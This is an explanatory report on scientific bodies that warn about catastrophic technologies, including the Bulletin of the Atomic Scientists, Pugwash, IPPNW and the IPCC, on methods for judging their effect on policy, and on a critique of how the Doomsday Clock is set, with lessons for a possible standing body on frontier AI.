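# Scientific bodies that warn of catastrophic technologies, their effect on policy, and what a standing body for frontier AI could learn from them

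## What are these scientific bodies, and how do they try to affect policy?

Since 1945 scientists have repeatedly organised themselves to warn governments about technologies that could cause a catastrophe. They warned first about nuclear weapons, then about damage to the ozone layer and the climate, and now about artificial intelligence. Some of these groups were commissions, which report once and dissolve, and others are standing bodies, which have a continuing mandate. Four of the best known are the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their record is newly relevant because governments are setting up scientific bodies for AI, including a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Any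 permanent body for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and agents of the day) would face many of the choices that these four made decades ago.

### Four bodies and their routes to policy

The four differ most in how they try to reach governments, and the Bulletin does so through public warnings. It began in December 1945 as the newsletter of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of about 200 people, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). They made up some 90 per cent of the scientists at the Chicago laboratory that had worked on the theory of the atomic bomb. The University at Albany's archive entry, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1945-1973*, credits two editors, Eugene Rabinowitch and Hyman Goldsmith, with starting it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) names Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer as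 founders. Both accounts could be right if "founder" includes eminent backers.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is an American non-profit that describes itself as a media organisation. It publishes a magazine and a free website, but most people know it for the Doomsday Clock, whose hands are set closer to midnight as the danger of man-made catastrophe grows. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, the wife of a Manhattan Project physicist, drew the Clock for the magazine's cover in 1947. She put it at seven minutes to midnight because, as the Bulletin quotes her, "it suited my eye." Today a board of experts sets the hands every year, and in January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight.

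Pugwash avoids publicity and relies on private dialogue between rivals. On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in which eleven eminent scientists called for an end to the arms race and urged their colleagues to meet and discuss the danger. Kraft and Sachse (2020) report in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957 in the town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the businessman Cyrus Eaton's expense. A small committee then ran the conferences and chose the guests largely on personal recommendation. Delegates spoke on the understanding that nobody would quote them by name outside the room. For decades Pugwash had hardly any legal form. Its leaders refused to register it as a non-governmental organisation until 1991 because they feared that registration would erode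 its independence and slow it down in a crisis. It still has no formal membership, though an elected Council now governs it. Its main product is the meetings and what participants take home from them.

American and Soviet doctors, among them the cardiologists Bernard Lown and Evgueni Chazov, founded IPPNW in 1980 to campaign as physicians against nuclear war. They combined medical knowledge of burns, blast injuries and radiation with data that Japanese colleagues had collected on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and warned that nuclear war would be a final epidemic for which doctors had no cure and no useful response. According to IPPNW's *A brief history*, the federation had grown to some 200,000 doctors, health workers and concerned citizens by the end of the Cold War. It works through national affiliates, such as Physicians for Social Responsibility in the United States, which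 taught the public and organised citizens to press their own governments, so IPPNW is closer to a protest movement than the other three bodies.

The IPCC is only partly "scientist-led", a term that fits the Bulletin, Pugwash and the founders of IPPNW well enough. Scientists write its reports, but its members are governments, which commission the reports, argue over the timetable and approve each report's short opening summary line by line. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the panel in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. It produces assessments, in which many experts review what is known on a subject in a structured way for people who must make decisions. Each cycle yields one report on the physical science of climate change, one on impacts and adaptation, one on cutting emissions, and a synthesis. Carbon Brief's *Why the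 standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* explains that the panel's rules require these reports to be relevant to policy yet "neutral with respect to policy".

The routes overlap. Rabinowitch edited the Bulletin while he sat on Pugwash's ruling committee, and the magazine printed Pugwash's 1958 declaration of its aims. IPPNW began as quiet contact between Soviet and American doctors and later became a campaign.

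### Track II dialogue

Pugwash holds what are now called Track II dialogues, unofficial policy talks between well-connected people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. Such talks predate the term, which comes from the American diplomat Joseph Montville. He coined "Track Two" in the early 1980s to distinguish unofficial contacts from official diplomacy, which he called Track One. For example, the Oslo process between Israelis and Palestinians began as a Track II dialogue and later became an official negotiation.

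The method depends mostly on who takes part. In the early 1960s John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who pioneered it, looked for "influentials", his term for people close to power who did not make the decisions themselves. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, he reasoned that officials come to defend positions, while influentials know the official position but are free to think beyond it. They meet in small groups, try to understand the dispute before bargaining over it, and take their ideas back to people who trust them. Organisers especially like to recruit retired senior officials.

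Governments have not always welcomed unofficial talks. Peter Jones, who studies them at the University of Ottawa, quotes former US Secretary of State George Shultz in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015). Shultz recalled that while in office he feared such talks would confuse other countries about the US position, and more than once had his department disown them. Pugwash met similar suspicion in Washington and London in its first years. According to Kraft and Sachse, this began to change around its 1960 Moscow conference, as Western governments came to see the meetings as useful and started sending scientific and defence advisers.

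### Epistemic communities

Track II explains how an idea can travel between rival states, but not why a government would listen to experts in the first place. For that, political scientists often turn to the notion of an epistemic community: a network of experts with shared knowledge and aims that governments turn to when they are uncertain. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, gave the concept its standard form. Members of such a network hold four things in common:

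- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a policy project to which they apply their skills.

A whole discipline does not qualify on this definition. Physicists share standards of evidence and may agree on nothing about disarmament.

In Haas's account, specialists gain influence because ministers facing a technical problem may not know what their own country's interest is. Ministers need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it, which they can't learn from raw data or intelligence about other states' intentions. Specialists provide that explanation, and the state uses it to work out its interest. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view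 of the problem can persist after the need for it has passed. In one case from the volume Haas introduced, specialists on the ozone layer framed the problem before governments negotiated over it, and identified policies for those governments to adopt.

Haas himself acknowledges that his theory has limits, because how far governments follow the experts depends heavily on which states hold power and what they want. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, adds that these networks vary in influence rather than simply existing or not, and that explaining the variation requires looking at how they work internally.

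The network is also different from an organisation. Emanuel Adler, who applied Haas's concept to nuclear arms control, called Pugwash a "switchboard" through which experts made and kept up their connections. That seems right, since participants did not share one view of the arms race, and Kraft and Sachse find that posturing along national and bloc lines was a constant feature of the meetings.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

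Ministers may ignore even experts who have access to them. The most widely used explanation comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues, who argue that users of research look for salience, credibility and legitimacy. They set out this framework in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a working paper on how research informs decisions, and published it in a scientific journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

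Credibility depends on whether users find the information technically sound. The IPCC's founders, for example, concentrated on peer review and careful vetting of participants. Few ministers can check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part, the organisation's record, and whether other people already believe it.

Information is salient if it bears on a decision that the user faces, at a time when it can still make a difference. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience because it addressed questions that hardly interested the governments in the UN biodiversity convention, and those governments largely ignored it.

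Legitimacy means that users think the process is fair and takes their concerns and circumstances into account. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question the panel because it included so few scientists from their part of the world.

Cash and colleagues also argue that credibility, salience and legitimacy depend on the audience, so a report may look credible in Washington and illegitimate in Nairobi. They add that a report that falls below a threshold on any one of the three will fail, however well it does on the others. Their evidence comes from water management, farm research, fisheries and El Niño forecasting, which are very different from nuclear weapons. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* raises a more basic objection. It draws on over seventy interviews with policy-makers in the urban water sector, which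 suggest that the three qualities reflect how scientists see the matter. The study's alternative list is applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Two of those are close to salience, so the study mainly suggests that scientists tend to worry about credibility more than their readers do, rather than refuting the original three.

### Three tests, and why they conflict

Credibility, salience and legitimacy describe how a body looks to the people it advises. Three simpler criteria are enough to compare the bodies themselves: independence, expertise and policy influence.

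A scientific body's independence depends on who funds it, who appoints its people, who approves what it publishes, and who can punish it for unwelcome findings. Pugwash's formal rules support its independence. The charter that Pugwash (2026) adopted in April lists national groups, governments, foundations and individual donors as sources of money, so no single funder need dominate. Under the bylaws of Pugwash (2025), the Council elects its own members, who may not represent any government or organisation. During the Cold War, however, Pugwash faced political pressures that required no change to its rules. The Soviet scientists on the ruling committee belonged to their country's political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Western participants were accused of being communist stooges, and the physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped to plan the first conference, stepped back because he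 feared his left-wing politics would damage the project.

Scientific bodies can face pressure from readers as well as governments, because a body that earns money from its warnings has some reason to keep issuing them. The Bulletin has lived largely on grants and magazine subscriptions, and Associations Now (2018), a trade publication, notes that the Bulletin's success has at times put the magazine's funding at risk.

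Scientific bodies differ in what their members know and how close those members are to the technology. The Chicago scientists of 1945 had helped to develop the atomic bomb they were warning about, and few later bodies can match that. Even in Pugwash, two of the leading Western figures, Rabinowitch and Joseph Rotblat, worked in biophysics and radiation biology respectively, fields far removed from weapons design. The doctors of IPPNW knew what a bomb does to the human body, but this gave them no special authority on missile numbers or verification. The Bulletin's present board covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, and no one can be an insider in all three.

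Policy influence means that a government did something it would not otherwise have done, or did it sooner or differently. This is much harder to establish than access or fame. For example, Iranians and Westerners held unofficial talks for years before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Asked whether these talks caused the deal, Jones answers "Probably not", but he is sure that they helped to set the stage, since some of the same people later took part in the official negotiations.

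Doing well on one test often makes a body do worse on another. People who work on Track II call one version of this the autonomy dilemma. Well-connected participants can get a hearing for their ideas, but they tend to think like the officials they used to be. Outsiders may think more freely, but officials may not know or trust them. Jones sees no easy solution. Expertise and independence can conflict in a similar way, because the people who know a dangerous technology best have usually built it and often still depend on whoever funded the work.

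Cash and colleagues describe the same problem from the audience's perspective. When decision-makers help set the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but also more likely to look politically influenced. Scientists who keep their distance protect their credibility but risk answering questions that decision-makers aren't asking.

The IPCC's member governments are currently disputing when its next reports should come out. Many want them in 2028, in time for the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, because reports that miss it would matter less. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want longer, arguing that experts and governments in poorer countries need more time to prepare and review the reports. By March 2026 the panel had held five sessions without agreeing on the dates. Kari de Pryck, who studies the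 panel at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

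## How can anyone tell whether a scientific body changed policy?

An outsider can check a scientific body's independence and expertise through records such as its list of funders or the careers of its board members. Its influence on policy is harder to check, because that requires comparing what the government did with what it would have done without the body. The difference is the body's counterfactual influence.

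Researchers can't measure a scientific body's effect on policy with a controlled trial, because chance doesn't decide which governments receive its advice. Governments tend to ask for advice once they are already worried, and a worried government might have acted anyway. The Cold War also happened only once, so researchers have no second one to compare it with, and advice that reached Moscow could soon affect Washington too. Researchers therefore use four weaker methods: they count citations, trace the steps behind a decision, collect testimony and compare cases.

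### Direct and indirect influence

All four methods work better when the claim is precise. James Voorhees, a historian of the unofficial US-Soviet talks known as the Dartmouth Conference, distinguished direct influence on what a state does from indirect influence on "the climate of opinion in which policy is made". Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) apply his distinction to Pugwash in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. They judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too. For example, it was an early forum in which scientists compared what they knew about the health effects of radiation. Awareness of those effects helped establish the "nuclear taboo", the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's name for the strong norm against using nuclear weapons. No single decision marks when that norm was established.

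Researchers who study how governments use evidence make a similar distinction. *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy* (Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann, 2025) uses three categories from the sociologist Carol Weiss. Use is instrumental when evidence leads directly to a policy, conceptual when it shapes how officials think, and symbolic when officials cite it to win an argument. The paper quotes a 2004 survey in which about 40 per cent of government respondents rated university research at least moderately important for instrumental purposes, compared with 60 per cent for conceptual and 52 per cent for symbolic ones.

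Symbolic use can look like influence when there is little or none. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the COP28 climate talks, claimed that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels. According to *The global politics of scientific consensus* (2025), it could make this claim partly because the emissions-cutting section of the latest IPCC report mentions such phase-outs only once. The UAE was using the report, but the report is unlikely to have shaped the position of a major oil exporter.

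### Counting citations

The easiest method is to search policy documents for references to scientific papers. Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx (2016), in *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact*, searched for 191,276 papers on climate change and found that only 2,341, or 1.2 per cent, were mentioned in any policy document. Of those, 79 per cent were mentioned only once. That seems very little for a subject on which governments had been negotiating for decades. However, the database of policy documents mainly covered large organisations in Europe and North America, and the rate for scientific papers in general was even lower, under 0.5 per cent.

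Review articles made up 5.5 per cent of the climate papers but 12.1 per cent of those mentioned in policy documents, which suggests that people who write such documents prefer research that has already been summarised, as bodies like the IPCC do. About a quarter of all the mentions came from the IPCC itself, because the database counted its reports as policy documents. In those cases scientists were citing other scientists, which is at most a first step towards influencing a government.

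*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) uses 10,846 climate policy documents from Overton, a newer and larger database. It proposes that research reaches policy through a chain of documents, from scientific assessments to policy briefs and other plain summaries, then government reports, and finally legislation. Assessments contain thousands of references, briefs often leave them out, and laws usually have none, so tracking citations works worst at the end of the chain, where influence matters most.

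They also found that the number of climate policy documents peaked around the Copenhagen summit of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. The IPCC usually publishes two or three years before such events, so its reports may have prompted some of these documents, but the summits would have produced many without them. Citing a paper also doesn't mean accepting it. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank that critics accuse of spreading climate misinformation, cited 12,914 climate papers, more than twice as many as the World Health Organization.

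*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) identified who wrote 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations had cited between 2015 and 2023. In climate modelling, 258 scientists, 0.62 per cent of authors in the field, accounted for 30 per cent of the cited work, and they often wrote papers together. The team then paired 2,450 papers by this group with papers by others on nearly the same topic from about the same time. Policy documents cited 50 per cent of the group's papers and 28 per cent of the others. This suggests that reputation and contacts matter, but the matching did not cover quality, so better papers could explain some of the gap.

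The University of Tokyo's *Scientific papers cited in intergovernmental organization (IGO) documents concentrate* (2026), a summary of the published version of the study, reports that 31 per cent of the leading climate modellers were also IPCC authors. Intergovernmental reports may therefore cite these modellers' work partly because they or their colleagues help to write the reports. Citations of AI research are more widely spread.

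A citation does not prove that research influenced a policy. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) examined 86 New South Wales government documents on childhood obesity. Just under half cited research on obesity, most often to support an argument or a choice of solution. The team could not always tell whether the research had influenced the policy or was cited for appearance. They concluded that a citation showed only that the research was accessible and relevant. They also found places where officials had considered research without citing it. Only 21 of the 86 documents were public and cited peer-reviewed work on obesity, so an automated search would have missed most of them.

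Tracing influence through citations hardly works for Pugwash, because its delegates spoke off the record and conversations leave few citations. Surveys that Haunschild and colleagues review found that policymakers prefer talking to colleagues and experts to reading academic papers.

### Process tracing

In process tracing, researchers start from one decision and look for evidence of each link between the supposed cause and the outcome. For a scientific body, they usually need evidence that the scientists had the idea before the government did, that someone carried it to officials, that the officials used it in their deliberations, and that it changed the decision.

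Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests that differ in how much they can prove. Suppose that a group of scientists claims to have persuaded a government to stop testing a weapon:

- A straw-in-the-wind test makes the claim slightly more or less likely. It would help the group a little if the minister had met its members a month before the decision.
- A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not prove it. If the government had made up its mind before it heard the argument, the claim is false.
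- A smoking-gun test gives strong support if the claim passes, and failing it is not fatal. Minutes in which the minister gives the group's argument as her reason would count.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does this, though several together might.

The strength of a clue depends on what the researcher already knows. When a phrase from a scientists' paper turns up in a leader's speech, it is nearly conclusive evidence that the paper influenced the speech if the phrase was rare, but only weak evidence if everyone was using it.

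The gap is usually in the third link, because governments keep records of their deliberations closed. Kraft and colleagues point out that many sources on nuclear weapons remain classified. Opening an archive may not be enough, either. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied the Soviet side, said in a 1994 conversation that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to Spencer's notes (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

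Missing evidence counts against a body's influence only if we would expect to find that evidence had the body been influential. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* gives an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel: someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has good evidence that the pocket holds no change. Similarly, if a complete set of cabinet minutes never mentions a body's argument, that is good evidence that the argument did not influence the cabinet. A closed archive is not evidence either way, because nobody has searched it.

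The tracing must also cover rival explanations. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to study how Pugwash and IPPNW affected Soviet policy, including the path to the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Many observers believe that the two groups made almost no difference and that Ronald Reagan's government alone ended the Cold War. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, finds the book's case strong and says that Soviet positions under Mikhail Gorbachev were "at least in part" a product of such individuals and groups, which leaves room for other causes. A *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article notes that rival explanations are sometimes compatible, so evidence that Reagan's military spending mattered is not automatically evidence against the scientists' influence.

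### Testimony and prizes

Where documents are missing, people often rely on what leaders said. Heads of state sent messages of support to Pugwash's annual conferences in the 1960s, and Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev later acknowledged its work. Kraft and colleagues treat this as a sign that its contributions mattered politically. It is weak evidence, because a leader gives up nothing by praising scientists. A leader may also prefer to be remembered as persuaded by good arguments rather than as having run out of money or given way to a rival. The scientists aren't neutral witnesses either, and several histories of Pugwash are by people who belonged to it or were close to it.

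Prizes can overstate a body's influence for a different reason, which is that they can reward effort alone. The Nobel committee gave the 1995 Peace Prize to Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat "for their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms", and it did not have to show that any government had acted differently because of those efforts.

Researchers' reports of their own influence vary widely. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, a review of earlier studies, includes one survey in which 73 per cent of respondents said their work had affected policy, and another in which 13 per cent did. The two groups did different kinds of research, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in influence, but nobody could tell how much from the answers alone.

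Testimony is stronger evidence when the witness had a reason to say the opposite. If an official who disliked a body admits that it changed his mind, his admission is better evidence than a dozen messages of support, and so is a diary entry from the time. Public testimony can also understate influence. George Shultz, for example, had his department disown unofficial talks, so he was unlikely to credit them in public while in office.

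### Comparing cases

Each of these methods can go wrong if researchers apply it only to successes. The British system for evaluating university research asks for case studies of impact, and a recent round had 6,975 of them. Some critics call such studies "fairy tales of influence", and Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx agree that they are biased towards success stories. Suppose that a body pressed governments on twenty issues and they acted on three. Someone who studied only those three might credit the body's success to its chairman's connections, even though the same chairman was just as well connected during the seventeen failures.

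A better design compares failures with successes, either by the same body on two issues or on the same issue in two countries. But there are few scientific bodies of this kind, and they differ in so many ways that comparison alone can rarely show which difference mattered. Collier therefore argues that comparisons of a few cases also urgently need evidence from within each case.

Averages can mislead too, because a body's influence may rest on one or two large wins, and the verdict on it may then depend on a single disputed case. According to Spencer's notes, Evangelista thought outsiders had difficulty reaching the Soviet leadership before 1989, but that the leadership carried out the ideas that caught on. In a system like that, a body could fail for decades and then matter a great deal. If it raised the chance of one important treaty from 40 to 50 per cent, that could justify its whole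 cost, but no historian could detect the difference with confidence.

Slow results also complicate the comparison. Bornmann, Haunschild and Marx quote an estimate that research evidence takes around 15 years to reach practice. A new AI panel could therefore have little visible effect in its first few years and still prove useful, but AI changes so quickly that a 15-year lag would make most of its advice worthless.

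### A scale of evidence

Much disagreement about these bodies comes from treating evidence for a small claim as evidence for a large one. The scale below lists four claims, each usually harder to establish than the one above it.

| Step | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Decision-makers meet the body's members or read its work | Attendance lists, records of meetings, messages of support |
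| Uptake of ideas | Officials or the public begin to use the body's findings or concepts | Citations, borrowed terms in speeches, changes in opinion that follow the body's work |
| Decision changed | A government does something that it would not otherwise have done, or does it sooner or differently | Minutes, successive drafts, testimony from opponents, and a search for rival explanations |
| Outcome changed | The danger itself falls because of that decision | Fewer weapons or lower emissions than a credible estimate of what would have happened anyway |

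Indirect influence belongs at the second step and direct influence at the third. A body can reach the second step without the first, as the Bulletin might if its warnings persuaded voters who then put pressure on politicians. A body can also reach the next-to-last step without the last, since a treaty that bans only what neither side wanted to build doesn't reduce the danger.

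## Has the Doomsday Clock affected what governments do?

There is little evidence that the Doomsday Clock has changed any government's decision, though it certainly gets attention. Joseph Cirincione, former head of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports work against nuclear weapons, called it "probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk" in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). But the Clock's defenders cite how many people notice it rather than decisions it changed. The atomic scientists' clearest success in Washington came in 1945 and 1946, before the Clock existed.

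### How the board sets the hands

For the Clock's first 26 years, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, alone moved the hands when he thought events called for it, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Kelvey (2023) interviewed for *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?* After Rabinowitch died in 1973, a group of scientists took over. In 2008 the Bulletin split its board of directors in two, and one half, the Science and Security Board, now sets the hands. Its members also advise the editors, speak to the press and find experts to join them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page, so the board has a large say in choosing its own successors. Members serve limited terms, and Spinazze (2022) names four who left together when theirs ended.

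The board had 18 members in 2024, including ex officio ones. Its chair, Daniel Holz, is an astrophysicist who works on gravitational waves. Others study warhead verification, infectious disease or the atmosphere, and one, Susan Solomon, helped to explain the Antarctic ozone hole. Several have worked inside government. Until January 2025, Jill Hruby, a more recent member, ran the agency that looks after America's nuclear warheads. The board has less expertise in AI. The closest to an AI specialist on the 2024 list was Herb Lin, who studies cyber policy, and nobody on the list builds AI models for a living.

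A separate Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates, advises before the hands move but does not set them. The Science and Security Board usually meets in November and announces its decision in January.

The Bulletin publishes a long statement of reasons each year, but no formula for turning them into a time. In 2022 a team of Stanford undergraduates tried to work out the method from the Bulletin's archives for an ethics competition, and failed. Their coach describes the attempt in Vaidyanathan (2022), *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, which the Bulletin, to its credit, published. He was also a research assistant to Scott Sagan, a board member, but even he could not explain how an event becomes a number of seconds. One student guessed that the members had "figured out what the general vibe was and put a number for the vibe".

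### Who pays for it

The Bulletin is a 501(c)(3) organisation, an American charity whose donors can deduct their gifts, and it now relies mainly on those gifts. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Bulletin Of The Atomic Scientists*, show revenue of $2.21 million in the year to June 2024, 87 per cent of it from contributions, and spending of $2.85 million. Revenue varies widely from year to year. It was $6.02 million in the year to June 2022 and $1.54 million in the next.

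The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $3.5 million for the 2025 financial year, with 34 per cent from donors, 23 per cent from donated goods and services, 19 per cent from foundations and only 8 per cent from the magazine. The breakdown has no line for government money, so a president whom the board criticises cannot easily punish the Bulletin by cutting its funding.

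Private donors could, in principle, influence the Clock's settings. Edmund "Jerry" Brown, the former governor of California and the Bulletin's executive chair, was also one of the top sponsors of its fundraising evening in November 2025. According to its annual report, the Clock announcement reliably brings in new newsletter subscribers. An outsider can't tell whether any of this affects the settings, because the board deliberates in private.

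### What the settings track

The Clock has moved 27 times. The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 24 moves up to 2022, eight of them backward, and all three moves since have been forward. The table gives some of the main settings, with reasons from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

| Date | Time to midnight | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The artist chose the time for its look |
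| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs |
| October 1962 | 7 minutes, unchanged | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | US-Soviet dialogue had almost stopped |
| 1988 | 6 minutes | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Treaty cutting strategic weapons (START) |
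| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate risk, worsened by disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders had failed to change course |
| 27 January 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers, collapsing agreements |

The Clock's settings cannot be probabilities. It stood at seven minutes in 1947, when only the United States had the bomb, and again during the missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov was arguing against starting a war (UnHerd, 2020). Any rule for converting minutes into risk would have to assign both moments the same danger. If risk were inversely proportional to the time left, January 2026 would be five times as dangerous as the missile crisis and twelve times as dangerous as 1991. The comparison with 1991 might be defensible, but the comparison with the missile crisis is very hard to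 believe.

Wellerstein explains that the Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis because only one man set it, and the crisis happened before he had a chance to update it. On 24 October 1962 the nuclear chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the magazine on a flight to Washington, unsure that anyone would live to print it. He wrote "Midnight is upon us", according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. People still tend to remember the Clock as if it had tracked the danger as it changed. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The death of the doomsday clock* (2026), a blog post calling for the Clock's abolition, wrongly says that it came closest to midnight during the Cuban crisis.

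The Clock's hands do track whether governments are cooperating. Five of the eight backward moves followed the signing of an arms control treaty. The other three came after a spell of restraint between the superpowers in the late 1950s, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and in early 2010, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating nuclear cuts and the Copenhagen climate summit had just ended. Simon Beard, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, suggested to Kelvey that we read the Clock as a judgement on how leaders are responding to danger, not as a forecast of when disaster will strike. That would explain why the Clock moved back five minutes in 1963, a year after the closest brush with nuclear war.

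The Clock's influence is harder to show if its hands move because governments have signed a treaty. A graph of Clock settings against treaties would then show a strong relationship, but the treaties would be moving the Clock.

### What the board asked for in 2026

The most recent setting came with requests, which makes it a fairer test. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board made four main ones:

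- The United States and Russia should resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear-armed states should avoid destabilising missile defences and explosive tests.
- Governments should prevent the creation of "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, and cooperate to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats.
- The US Congress should reject President Trump's policies against renewable energy and pay for faster emission cuts.
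- The United States, Russia and China should discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control.

The board discusses AI more fully in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026). Its members worry that armed forces will rely too heavily on systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, even if a human always makes the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. They criticise the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety, and expect AI-made falsehoods to make every other threat harder for societies to deal with. They do not discuss the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI systems, the danger that many AI researchers worry about most. The board has few AI specialists, so this is perhaps unsurprising, but it limits what a standing body for frontier AI could learn from the Clock.

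The board's first request concerned New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which was due to expire on 5 February, nine days after the announcement. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the board urged both countries to keep to the treaty's main limits, exchange data and start negotiating at once. The treaty lapsed on schedule, which was hardly the response the board wanted. The two countries could still respect the limits without it, so the lapse does not settle whether they will do what the board asked.

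The other requests are difficult to score because they call for "meaningful" guidelines and "feasible" steps without setting a date or threshold, so a government could hold one meeting and claim to have complied. The board does judge its own record harshly. Its 2026 statement opened by complaining that the major powers had grown more aggressive instead of heeding its 2025 warning. That admission is more persuasive than a claim of success would have been, although a story of ignored warnings also supports the Clock's message of danger.

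### The critics and the Bulletin's replies

The psychologist Steven Pinker has attacked the Clock as misleading, since nuclear war does not approach on a schedule. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, replied that he should acquaint himself with the "painstaking and serious process" behind the time. Her reply only partly answers him, because a careful process can't turn an opinion into a measurement. The Stanford students had also tried to learn how the process works and couldn't. The team's captain, Sarah Yribarren, suggested publishing a codebook that shows how events translate into seconds. Vaidyanathan argued that with a more transparent process the seconds could stand for probabilities, and perhaps should.

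A codebook would be hard to write, because in 2007 the Bulletin widened the Clock to cover climate change and new technologies, as Hanes recounts. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who had chaired the Board of Sponsors, objected in the Wall Street Journal. The Spectator quotes his argument that the threats "are different in kind", since nuclear weapons could end civilisation in a day and greenhouse gases could not. A partial answer comes from Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate scientist on the board. In a magazine article excerpted in MetaFilter's *Unwind the Doomsday Clock?*, he suggested that warming that left the world uninhabitable for about half of humanity might count as a climate midnight. The same article notes that the world is not on course for anything near that, though climate change is one of the reasons the Clock stands at 85 seconds to midnight.

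Krauss also wanted the Bulletin either to confine itself to accurate information or to admit that it is an advocacy organisation. The Bulletin's annual report describes how its staff brief campaign groups before each announcement, share outreach materials and suggest ways to use the Clock. Groups that took this up include the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, and Physicians for Social Responsibility, IPPNW's American affiliate. Alexandra Bell, who now runs the Bulletin, told UChicago News that the Clock is a metaphor for danger but "also a call to action". There is nothing wrong with this, but it is advocacy, which supports Krauss's point and fits poorly with the Bulletin's description of the board as a source of "objective external perspectives".

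Conservative critics make the stronger charge that the Clock follows party politics. In The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026), the sociologist Anne Hendershott argues that the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 should have moved the hands back. The board held that nobody knew what had become of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that the strikes might have persuaded Iran to seek a bomb in secret. Reasonable analysts could take either side of this disagreement.

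Hendershott also cites a Heritage Foundation comparison: the Clock moved forward in January 2020, under Trump, when North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon for over two years, but did not move in 2016, under Obama, when North Korea tested two. However, the next annual setting, in January 2017, moved the Clock forward by half a minute, which weakens the comparison. The longer record doesn't fit a simple partisan explanation either, since six of the eight backward moves came under Republican presidents.

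But all six came before 1992. The current executive chair is a former Democratic governor, several board members served under Obama or Biden, and in its 2026 statement the board accuses Trump of waging "war on renewable energy". Whether or not the board is right about him, the administration it most needs to persuade has an easy reason to ignore the board.

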